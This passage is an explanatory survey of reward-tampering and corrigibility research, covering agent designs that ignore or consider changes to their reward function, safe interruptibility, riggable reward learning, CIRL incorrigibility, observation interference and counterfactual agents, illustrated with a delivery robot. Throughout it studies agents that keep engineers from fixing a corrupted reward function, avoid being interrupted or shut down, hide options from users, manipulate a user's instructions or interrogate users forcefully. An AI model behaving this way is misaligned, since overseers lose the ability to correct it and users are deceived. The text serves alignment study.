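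The agent's action A_1 can still change Θ_2, but the path from A_1 through Θ_2 to the reward is gone, because nothing in the diagram of what the agent is maximizing leads from Θ_2 to its later actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. The function no longer has to be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it would never see the later functions. A TI-ignoring delivery vehicle would therefore not restore its program to recover the clue about the side gate, though a TI-considering one might.

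With ten deliveries to go, the repair value is 0 for all four faults, and so is the value of prevention. If a repair means losing one delivery, the agent won't repair swapped values, since it predicts 9 with the repair and 10 without. The lost delivery makes no difference only when everything is worth 0.

This indifference helps when somebody else makes the repair. Keeping an engineer out would also take time and gain the agent nothing, so the agent lets the engineer in. If the engineer restores the swapped function after the fifth delivery, the agent will have delivered five rocks and will then deliver five diamonds.

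"Ignoring" describes how the agent plans. The agent may still know that an engineer is on the way and what will happen afterwards. Everitt and colleagues made the same point in 2016 about an earlier version of this design, which can accurately model its own modification and still leave the consequences out of its calculation.

### Interruptions in a warehouse

The idea of leaving future changes out of the calculation comes from work on switching robots off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward when this happens, so it has more incentive to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in matters more to its designers.

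In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by moving to a second state, where a human may interrupt it and force it to take an action worth 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore never moves, so the human never gets to interrupt it.

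Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, not as part of the task. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again, however often it has been interrupted before. Such an agent moves to the second state and accepts the interruptions. They prove that some common learning algorithms already have this property and that others need only a small change.

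A TI-ignoring agent treats changes to its reward function the way Orseau and Armstrong want their agent to treat interruptions, neither preventing nor seeking them. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, in which case not seeking interruptions is good. An agent with a broken reward function should seek repair, and the TI-ignoring design gives it no reason to.

### Why the agent in the grid gets corrected

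The 2021 paper reports a more encouraging result for its own grid, where the reward function initially favours rocks and visiting the user corrects it. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks, while an optimal TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. It looks as though the TI-ignoring agent chose to have its reward function repaired.

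The layout of the grid explains the result. The agent starts in the top row with a wall on its right and the user on the tile directly below. All the rocks and diamonds lie further down and to the right, so every shortest route to a rock begins with a step onto the user's tile. Going around the user means first stepping left, which adds two steps. Each step of delay reduces the agent's total reward, because it receives reward at every step for the objects already in the goal area. The TI-ignoring agent takes the short route because its current reward function rewards rocks. On the way, the user changes that function to reward diamonds instead.

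If the user stood in the top left corner instead, the same agent would walk straight down, never meet the user and deliver rocks, because a visit would take extra steps and gain it nothing under its present reward function. Under Ward and colleagues' test for why an agent acts, the correction in the original grid is a side effect, since the agent would step on that tile even if the correction were sure to happen anyway.

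The same indifference can do harm. If the agent had a correct reward function and one of the tiles that flip the function's values lay on the shortest route to a diamond, the agent would walk over that tile too.

### Three theorems about self-modification

In an earlier paper (2016), Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each of these ways of planning, using different names for them. They consider agents that can replace their own utility function or policy at any step, and they judge each agent's performance by its original utility function.

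The *hedonistic* agent corresponds to the standard agent, and its theorem is the one about switching to a function that always returns 1.

The *ignorant* agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring one. The theorem shows that this agent assigns equal value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at one step. This is because the agent predicts its future as if its present policy would stay in force, so the predicted observations and utilities are the same whichever modification it makes. The result holds for both good and bad modifications, so an ignorant agent may repair itself if this doesn't lower its expected utility, but it may just as well damage its own circuits.

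The *realistic* agent corresponds to the TI-considering one. By the theorem, if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so switching to a policy that would act worse after any one observation would lower its expected total utility, and an optimal agent won't make that switch. Repeating this argument at each step extends the result to the agent's whole run. The guarantee applies only to situations the agent actually reaches.

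Bill Hibbard proved an earlier result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent will leave its utility function alone if it modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, since a modification that doesn't change the expected value never passes Hibbard's test. Their own theorem doesn't need the test. The test matters a good deal for repair, because an ignorant agent that acts only on strict improvements will never repair its reward function, even when it would lose no reward by doing so.

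If the chess player from the 2016 paper were a realistic agent, it wouldn't type the command that sets its utility to 1, because its later self would have no reason to win games and would play worse as judged by its present utility function. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent interfering with the chess program that reports the results, because that changes the reward function's input rather than the function itself.

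The theorem about realistic agents shows that they protect their original utility function, even if it was broken from the start. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist when its designers try to change a badly specified utility function. They also note that if the agent is supposed to learn its utility function through gradual changes, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. A delivery vehicle that customers correct through an app would therefore have a motive to cut the data channel, and no motive to reconnect it if it failed.

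### Protection or openness to correction

Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two designs to the designer. A TI-considering agent is preferable if protecting the reward function from accidents matters more, and a TI-ignoring agent if letting users change the function matters more. However, a TI-considering agent protects its function only against accidents that haven't happened yet. If an accident does change the function, the agent then protects the changed function from users who try to correct it.

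The better choice therefore depends on how reliable the protection is and how soon someone would notice a fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the values will swap just before the first of ten deliveries. A TI-considering agent gives up one delivery to reduce this chance to 5%. If the swap happens anyway, it keeps the engineers out at no further cost and delivers nine rocks. By the intended reward function, its expected total is 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 9 = 8.1. A TI-ignoring agent takes no precautions, so its total depends on the engineers:

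| When engineers repair the TI-ignoring agent | Intended reward if the swap happens | Expected intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After two deliveries | 6 | 9.2 |
| After five deliveries | 0 | 8.0 |
| Never | −10 | 6.0 |

The TI-ignoring agent does better when engineers respond promptly, but much worse when there are no engineers. This matters because a corrupted reward function can do more harm than most other damage. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, observe that most accidents leave things roughly as they would have been if the agent had never existed, whereas an agent with a corrupted reward function may actively make them worse. A vehicle with a broken axle delivers nothing, for an intended reward of 0, while one with swapped reward values delivers ten rocks, for an intended reward of −10.

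Everitt and Hutter also compare the two designs, under the older names TI-considering and TI-ignoring. A TI-considering agent will try to stay safe from hackers and avoid damaging its reward function while improving its own software. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't mind when its designers correct the function, but it may build or program other machines to help it, and correcting the agent doesn't necessarily correct them. If a vehicle with swapped values had set up three helpers to fetch rocks, they could keep fetching rocks after an engineer had repaired the vehicle.

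It is also easier to turn a TI-ignoring agent into a TI-considering one than the reverse, because only the TI-considering agent will resist the change. Designers who are unsure whether the reward function is correct could therefore start with the TI-ignoring design and switch once they have checked the function. If they start with the TI-considering design and then find a fault in the function, the agent has a motive to stop them from changing either the function or the way it plans.

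A TI-ignoring agent also does badly when it knows in advance that a repair is coming. If its values are swapped and an engineer is scheduled to restore them after the fifth delivery, the agent will keep delivering rocks until then. Its final intended reward will be −5 + 5 = 0, when it would have been 5 if the agent had waited. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar problem about a robot that someone switches off at two o'clock every night. The robot should not resist, but it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. They think this may need a completely different solution.

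## Agents that learn the intended reward function from evidence

Designers can make an agent unsure which reward function they intend and have it treat their corrections as evidence, so that it can prepare for corrections it knows are coming. Such an agent may have a reason to repair the data channel that carries this evidence. This depends on how the agent learns, because some learning processes let it choose what it will "learn".

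### Learning an answer or choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child's reward function will reward becoming a banker, and if the parent says "doctor", it will reward becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career, so the child can expect a reward of 10 from the first function and 1 from the second. The child's beliefs about its parents determine what kind of learning this is:

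- If the child knows that its parents agree but not which career they favour, either parent's answer reveals something that was settled before the child asked. The learning is *uninfluenceable*.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking one parent is no more likely to lead to banking than asking the other. The learning is *unriggable*. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent decides its career whenever the parents disagree.
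- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. The learning is *riggable*.

Formally, a learning process gives a probability for each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ), one set for each possible environment μ, such that

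P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The history then only helps the agent work out which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over the histories a policy could produce, is the same for every policy.

The second case in the list fails the stricter definition. In the environment where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, so the formula requires banking to be right with probability 1 in that environment. A child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so the formula also requires medicine to be right with probability 1, which contradicts the first requirement.

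Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates these definitions into Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. In a comment on that post, Ryan Carey guessed that uninfluenceable learning means the agent's choice has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while unriggable learning means it has no effect on average.

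An effect that averages out can still be harmful. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. White's victory is the rewarded outcome half the time whether or not the agent switches, so the process is unriggable. The agent switches because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

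A riggable learning process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because it then gets a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would leave it 1 better off under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a loss.

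The same differences affect repair. Suppose the phone line to the mother is dead and the line to the father works.

| What the child believes | Best expected reward with the mother's line dead | With both lines working | Repair value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Each answers independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 1 | 10 | +9 |

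In the last row, the child has a strong motive to repair its mother's line even though it already knows what she will say. If it had to accept the father's answer whenever his line worked, it would have an equally strong motive to leave that line broken. A riggable learner wants channels whose answers lead to more reward, even if it learns nothing from them.

### The direct learning agent

Everitt and colleagues describe an uninfluenceable design called the *direct learning agent*. It treats the intended reward function as a fixed, hidden fact and maximizes the expected intended reward:

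E[ R(S_{k+1}; Θ_intended) + … + R(S_m; Θ_intended) | everything observed up to step k ]

Unlike the standard agent's sum, this one contains only Θ_intended, which the agent can't change. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function the designers might intend, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ_intended | feedback) ∝ P(Θ_intended) × P(feedback | Θ_intended)

The last factor is the *likelihood*, the probability of this feedback if a given reward function were the intended one.

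The agent can still affect the feedback, F_t. In the diagram, the relevant path is

A_1 → F_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3

Everitt and colleagues adapt their three assumptions to this agent. Feedback must affect the world only through the agent's actions, the intended reward function must not directly affect the state of the world, and rewards must not depend on the feedback. Under the first and third assumptions, feedback can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent can have a reason to influence the feedback only to make it more informative. Under the second, the feedback carries information only about the intended reward function. The agent's only possible motive for influencing its data channel is therefore to learn more about what the designers want, so the channel's repair value is never negative.

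This guarantee can fail if its assumptions don't hold. If every customer message also suspended the vehicle for as long as two deliveries take, the feedback would affect the world directly. A vehicle already fairly sure what its customers want might then prefer a broken channel. If the designers added a point for every five-star rating, rewards would depend on the feedback, and a vehicle that expected bad ratings would gain less from repairing the channel than one that expected good ones.

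In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible. If the user stood in the top left corner, where the TI-ignoring agent would never go, the direct learning agent would make the detour as long as the information was worth the delay. It would ignore a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

A correct program for this agent scores each imagined future with what the agent would have learned about the intended reward function by the end of that future. Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer may be tempted to have the agent score all imagined futures with its best guess from the feedback so far, which produces a TI-ignoring agent.

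### Repairing a dead data channel

Suppose the agent with time for ten deliveries is 80% confident that the designers want diamonds and not rocks, and 20% confident in the reverse. Its data channel is dead. If the channel worked, the agent would learn which they want before the first delivery.

If the channel is dead, the agent's best plan is to deliver ten diamonds, for an expected total of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the channel works, the agent delivers the right objects for a total of 10, so the repair value is +4. Repairing the channel takes as long as one delivery, which leaves an expected total of 9. This is more than 6, so the agent makes the repair. The incorrectly programmed agent would not make it, because it values each diamond at its best guess of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and so expects 6 from ten diamonds but only 5.4 from a repair followed by nine.

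If the agent's confidence p in diamonds is at least one half, the repair value is 10 − 10(2p − 1) = 20(1 − p).

| Confidence in diamonds | Expected total with a dead channel | Repair value | Expected total after repairing | Does the agent repair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | +10 | 9 | Yes |
| 80% | 6 | +4 | 9 | Yes |
| 95% | 9 | +1 | 9 | Indifferent |
| 99% | 9.8 | +0.2 | 9 | No |

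The direct learning agent's motive to repair its reward sensor depends on how unsure it is about the intended reward function, whereas a standard agent's depends on how easily it can get reward.

A repaired channel may still make mistakes. If its readings are correct 90% of the time, an agent that is 80% confident in diamonds and follows the reading expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the repair value falls to +2. If the readings are correct only 80% of the time, a reading of "rocks" lowers the agent's confidence in diamonds to 50%. Delivering diamonds anyway is then as good as following the reading, so the repair value is 0. At a slightly lower accuracy, no reading would change the agent's decision. Because the repair uses up a delivery, the agent makes it only if the readings will be correct more than about 83% of the time.

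This agent can also plan around someone else's repair. Suppose an engineer will restore the channel halfway through the day, and the agent must spend half the day recharging. If it delivers first, it expects 5 × 0.6 = 3. If it recharges first, it will know what to deliver afterwards and expects 5, so it recharges while it waits for the repair.

### Trusting a stuck channel

These calculations assume that the agent knows about the damage. Suppose instead that the channel is stuck on "rocks" while the agent thinks it is working and 95% accurate. The designers want diamonds, and the agent starts out 80% confident of this. After one reading, its confidence in rocks is

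(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%

The agent delivers ten rocks and expects a total of about 6.5, but it earns −10 under the intended reward function. It has no motive to repair the channel, because there is nothing to repair in its own model. Asking again doesn't help. If it treats a second reading of "rocks" as independent evidence, its confidence rises to about 99%.

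A modest doubt about the channel would change this. Suppose the agent had thought from the start that the channel had a 10% chance of being stuck on "rocks". The first reading would then raise its confidence in rocks to only about 62%, and it would expect a reward of about 2.4 from delivering ten of them. If a repair guaranteed a fresh reading with 95% accuracy, the agent would repair the channel first, because it would expect 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 from doing so.

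The designers have to build this doubt into the likelihood. As Everitt and colleagues explain, they must specify the likelihood themselves because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from experience how feedback relates to it. One proposal is to derive the likelihood from the assumption that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. But that assumption doesn't cover a stuck channel, whose output need not resemble anything a person would send.

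### Errors in the agent's model

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses direct learning. It models a human and a robot as partners in a game, now often called an *assistance game*, where both receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The robot learns about the function by watching the human act. Critics of CIRL have focused on what happens when the robot's model is wrong.

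*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has mistyped the minus sign as a plus. The robot then values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the human orders. When θ is 1, the risky option is actually worth −50. This happens in 5% of cases, and the loss averages 2.5 over all cases, which is more than the robot can gain in the other 95%.

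An off switch doesn't help if a faulty robot can decide whether to obey it, because the robot sees no reason to obey. It would also have no reason to repair a broken order channel, since no order could change its choice. Carey shows that the human can secure an expected reward of 0.9 if the robot is hard-wired to obey the switch, but this fails if the robot can find a route on which the switch isn't available.

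*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots should sometimes ignore orders. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The paper proves that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences and acts on them does better than one that always obeys. This assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features people cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did much less harm, so the paper recommends erring towards models with too many features instead of too few.

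They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, then calculates what share it would have chosen to obey if each had been its first. If that share is low, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. The test relies on the robot picking whichever preferences make the orders most probable, without using a prior. Such a robot should obey almost any first order that makes sense under some preferences.

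Carey replies that a faulty robot can pass this kind of test. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. Each time the human orders the good action, the robot finds that it predicted the order perfectly. It concludes that its model is sound and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

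The model can also make feedback too weak to matter. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but it is one of two equally good moves for the other shape. The robot assumes that the person chooses moves as if working alone. Seeing the side move raises its confidence in the right shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts at 30% reaches at most 46%, so it completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. The same is true of any robot that starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape.

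The data channel is intact here, but the robot infers too little from the data. Such a robot would have no reason to restore its view of the person's next move if it lost it, by the same arithmetic as for the 80% accurate channel. Lazarski and Fisac solve the problem by having the robot assume that the person picks moves partly to inform it, so a single move settles the question. Other researchers had objected that this assumption makes the robot depend more on a correct model of the person. Lazarski and Fisac answer that it also makes the robot more responsive to what the person does, even if the model is inaccurate.

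### Learning enough to stop listening

Even when the agent has a good model, feedback becomes less valuable as the agent learns. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot's obedience fell over time until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Everitt, Lea and Hutter note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that researchers disagree over whether ignoring a shutdown command in such cases is desirable or a flaw.

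Whether the designers would want a broken data channel repaired depends on whether the agent's confidence is justified. If an agent that is 95% confident is right 95% of the time, the designers also gain only 1 on average from a working channel, so a repair that means giving up one delivery isn't worth making. But if agents with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the designers would gain 20 × 0.3 = 6 on average from a working channel. The overconfident agent would still calculate a gain of 1 and so have no reason to make the repair.

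An agent may still have a reason to repair its reward sensor if people's wishes change. In the repeated games of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's preference can differ from round to round, and the assistant sees only the human's action. What the assistant learned in earlier rounds may therefore not be enough to determine what the human wants in the next.

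An off switch does more than inform the agent, and a corrigible agent is expected to repair a broken one or at least report it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever it should, provided that it knows the person's values and what the person has observed, can control its own shutdown, and is never asked to shut down needlessly. Such an agent doesn't need a working switch to know when to stop, so it has no reason of its own to repair a broken one.

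They also describe a chatbot that manipulates a user into giving the opposite of the right instruction, then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down exactly when it should, but the user has lost control of it. Similarly, if a data channel reverses every message and the agent knows this, the agent learns as much from it as from a working channel. The repair value is therefore 0, even though the channel would mislead an engineer who relied on it to see what the customers want.

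### Getting information by unwelcome means

A motive to learn more can also lead an agent to go too far, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about the user's preferences. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent from steering toward a convenient answer, but not from pushing to get the answer sooner. An agent that is 80% confident in diamonds would give up almost four deliveries for a perfect reading. It would also wake a customer at three in the morning to get one if its model assigned no penalty to doing so.

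One reply is that people don't want to be interrogated, so a correct model of their preferences would include this preference. The agent would then weigh it against the value of the answer. But this reply depends on the model being complete, and Milli and colleagues found that omissions from the model do the most damage.

Researchers are building robots that influence people to reveal their goals instead of only observing them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) tests this with hide and seek, in simulation and with real robots. The seeker knows which strategies the hider might follow and must work out which one the hider is using.

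### Interfering with what people see

Feedback also depends on what people can observe. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever gain by reducing what that person sees. They call an action *observation-interfering* if it gives the person less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

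In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install CUDA, a software package, on a remote machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success, for an expected value of 0.5. The assistant's best policy is to repair the logging by turning it back on, even though this reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person can observe everything the assistant observes, the assistant never needs to interfere.

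An assistant with private information may need to hide some information from the person it is helping. In a second example, the person sees a list of available CUDA versions but doesn't know which ones work with the other software. The assistant knows but can't tell the person, so its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions.

This can give the assistant a motive to leave a fault unrepaired. Suppose four versions are available, only one is compatible, and a bug in the listing tool hides the other three. If the assistant can repair the tool but can't filter the list, repairing the tool would reduce the person's chance of picking a compatible version from 100% to 25%.

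Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to hide versions if it can send the person messages freely, though they add that real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. They also show that an assistant never has to interfere if one judges its whole policy instead of single actions. By that standard, hiding the incompatible versions isn't interference, because a person who knows that the assistant hides exactly those versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

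The assistant may also interfere in order to learn. In another example, a person picks one of two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for the person between this kind of computer and one with a graphics processor, so it needs to know which kind the person generally prefers. If it falsely labels one of the two computers as having a graphics processor, it can learn this from the person's choice. If a display fault produced the same false label, the assistant could have a reason not to correct it.

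This is compatible with the result for the direct learning agent, because the false label makes the person's feedback more informative about the intended reward function. That result rules out a motive to keep the agent's own data channel broken, but the agent can still have a motive to keep the person's display broken. In this example, the agent loses that motive if the person can state the preference directly.

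People's mistakes are a third reason. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, and a summary says only which option is better. Emmons and colleagues model a person who errs more often when the options are closer in value. With only the summary, the better option looks worth 4 to this person. At one level of error, the person gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

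A simulation measured the trade-off in hiding options from a person choosing among five products, where the person and the assistant each knew different things about the products' value. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average result. The more private information it had, the more products it was best to hide. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products.

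## Agents that follow the reward function a safe policy would have produced

A direct learning agent can go badly wrong if its designers misdescribe how feedback relates to what they want. The *counterfactual agent* does not need that description. It scores its results with the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a *safe policy*. This policy is a fixed way of acting that the designers choose in advance and do not optimize.

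Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If the goal is whatever the paper will contain in an hour, the agent can write down a reward function that is easy to satisfy. But if the goal is what the paper would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can't change it either. Writing its own note gives it no information about what the paper would otherwise have contained.

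### Two copies of the world

The graph for this agent is a *twin diagram*, in which most variables appear twice. In one copy, the agent's real actions lead to the real states S_t and the real implemented reward functions Θ_t. In the other, the safe policy chooses the actions, which lead to the states S̃_t and the reward functions Θ̃_t. The two copies share what the agent's choices can't affect, such as the starting state. The reward takes the state from the real copy and the reward function from the safe policy's copy, so the agent maximizes the expected value of

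R(S_{k+1}; Θ̃_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ̃_m)

An earlier version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues gives an algorithm for a similar agent that learns from user feedback. It evaluates each possible policy in four steps:

1. Predict the states and the feedback that this policy would lead to.
2. Use these and everything observed so far to infer what feedback the safe policy would have received in the same world.
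3. Turn that inferred feedback into a reward function.
4. Score the predicted real states with this function.

The third step can be simple because a safe policy doesn't tamper with feedback, so the agent can accept the result as it is. In the paper's example, a grid contains an expert and a fool who give different feedback. The safe policy crosses only the left half of the grid, where it can meet the expert but not the fool. Once the agent has explored the grid and learned how both respond, it follows the expert's feedback despite having met the fool too.

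### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert venue where half the guests are too young to drink. At the door, the robot can give a guest a wristband that marks them as an adult, refuse one, or check the guest's ID. It can also go by appearance, which is right two-thirds of the time. If the robot doesn't check the ID, there is a 1% chance that a human will check it and correct any mistake. The robot loses 1 point of reward for each ID check it makes and each mistake the human corrects. Later, at the bar, it gains 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

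If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, it expects about 0.50 per guest. If it gives them to everyone, it expects 0.99, because it can then sell a drink to almost every guest.

The counterfactual robot scores each sale by whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot always checked ID. Checking ID always gives the right answer, so the score depends on whether the guest is an adult. A guest who looks too young has a one in three chance of being an adult, so selling that guest a drink has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, whether or not the guest has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults.

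Always checking ID would be a bad way to run the venue. In their model, that policy has an expected total of −1 per guest. But the robot only has to predict the result of the safe policy, never to carry it out. If X is the guest having a wristband and h is what the robot has observed, the prediction is

Σ_s P(s | h) × P(X | s, safe policy)

where s is a possible starting state, such as the guest being an adult. The robot uses its observations to judge how likely each starting state is, then works out what the safe policy would have led to from there.

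### Repair as a way to learn

In the twin diagram, no arrow runs from the agent's real actions to the safe policy's copy. The real reward function can still affect the reward, but only because the agent may observe it and act on it. In Claim 5 of their paper, Everitt and colleagues conclude that if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, a counterfactual agent's only possible motive for influencing the real reward function is to make it more informative about the one the safe policy would have produced.

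A repair therefore has value to this agent only if the agent can learn from it. Suppose the agent with time for ten deliveries has swapped values, so that its program rewards rocks. The safe policy would have gone straight to the user, who would have corrected the program, and the agent knows this. It scores diamonds at +1 whatever its real program contains, so it can get 10 with or without a repair. The repair value is 0, so the agent leaves the program broken and delivers ten diamonds.

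Suppose the agent is only 80% sure that the user would have set the program to reward diamonds, and thinks the user would otherwise have chosen rocks. The calculation is the same as for the direct learning agent with a dead data channel. The agent expects 6 with the program broken and 10 if the user has already repaired it, because it could then read in the program which one the user chose. The repair value is +4, so the agent goes to the user even if that takes as long as one delivery.

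This motive disappears if the repair reveals nothing about what the user wanted. A mechanic who reinstalls a factory backup would restore the same values in every case, so the agent would have no reason to call one. It would also have no reason to get the program repaired if it could ask the user what they wanted.

Finally, suppose the damage would have happened whatever the agent did, and the safe policy would have left it unrepaired. The agent then scores its deliveries with the swapped function and delivers ten rocks. It gets 10 by its own objective, with or without a repair, and −10 by the intended reward function.

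| What the safe policy would have led to | Repair value | Does the agent repair? | What it delivers | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user corrects the program, and the agent is sure of this | 0 | No | 10 diamonds | 10 |
| The user sets the program, and the agent is 80% sure of the result | +4 | Yes | 9 diamonds | 9 |
| Nobody corrects the program | 0 | No | 10 rocks | −10 |

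In the last case, a repair by someone else doesn't help either. If an engineer restores the program after the fifth delivery, the agent lets the engineer in and then delivers five more rocks. A TI-ignoring agent would switch to diamonds after the repair and finish with an intended reward of 0. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update that the safe policy would not have led to. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider the method unsuitable for designers who want people to control the agent in the actual world.

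The agent's behavior also depends on what caused the damage. If its own rough driving corrupted the program, and the safe policy would have driven gently, the program would have stayed intact under the safe policy. The agent follows that intact program, so it delivers diamonds, as it should, and has no reason to repair its real program.

The agent can also want to delay a repair. Suppose there is a one-half probability that lightning swapped the values, and the safe policy would have left the program as it was. The agent hasn't read its program. If it reads the program before any repair, it learns which function the safe policy would have ended up with and can get 10. If an engineer restores the original values before the agent reads the program, the agent loses that evidence and expects 0. The repair value is therefore −10 until the agent has read the program, and 0 afterwards. This is consistent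 with Claim 5, because the unrepaired program is more informative.

### Choosing the safe policy

The safe policy should be one that would get the reward function repaired if it broke. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, going to a trustworthy user and waiting there would do this. The policy must not use the reward function to decide where to go, since a broken function could then keep it away from the user. It also shouldn't put pressure on the user, because the agent will treat the resulting correction as genuine.

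The repair should also come early. If the safe policy would have reached the user only after enough time for three deliveries had passed, the agent's objective scores the first three deliveries with the swapped function. The agent therefore delivers three rocks and then seven diamonds, for an intended reward of 4. The earlier algorithm avoids this problem by inferring a single reward function from all the feedback the safe policy would have received and applying it to every step.

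If the safe policy in the grid were to do nothing, it would never lead to the user, so the function would go on rewarding rocks. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes a similar point about methods that penalize an agent for changing the world compared with a baseline. Researchers often use inaction as the baseline, but inaction isn't always safe.

Inaction does work as the safe policy when a fault clears up by itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares objectives for AI systems when people's preferences change. One of these objectives is close to a counterfactual agent with inaction as its safe policy. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into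 a conspiracy theorist, but Bob goes back to his original preferences whenever the system leaves him alone. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system scores every step after the first by the preferences he would have recovered, so it has no reason to keep showing him conspiracies.

Carroll and colleagues find two weaknesses in this objective. First, a system that follows it gives up on helping people improve beyond the course they would have taken anyway, much as the counterfactual agent gives up on a program that nobody in the safe policy's copy would have repaired. Second, the objective can still lead to unwelcome influence. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and does nothing about it. A system that scores its actions by that ambition pushes him into poetry, and his actual preferences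 then turn against being a poet.

### What the agent's causal model must supply

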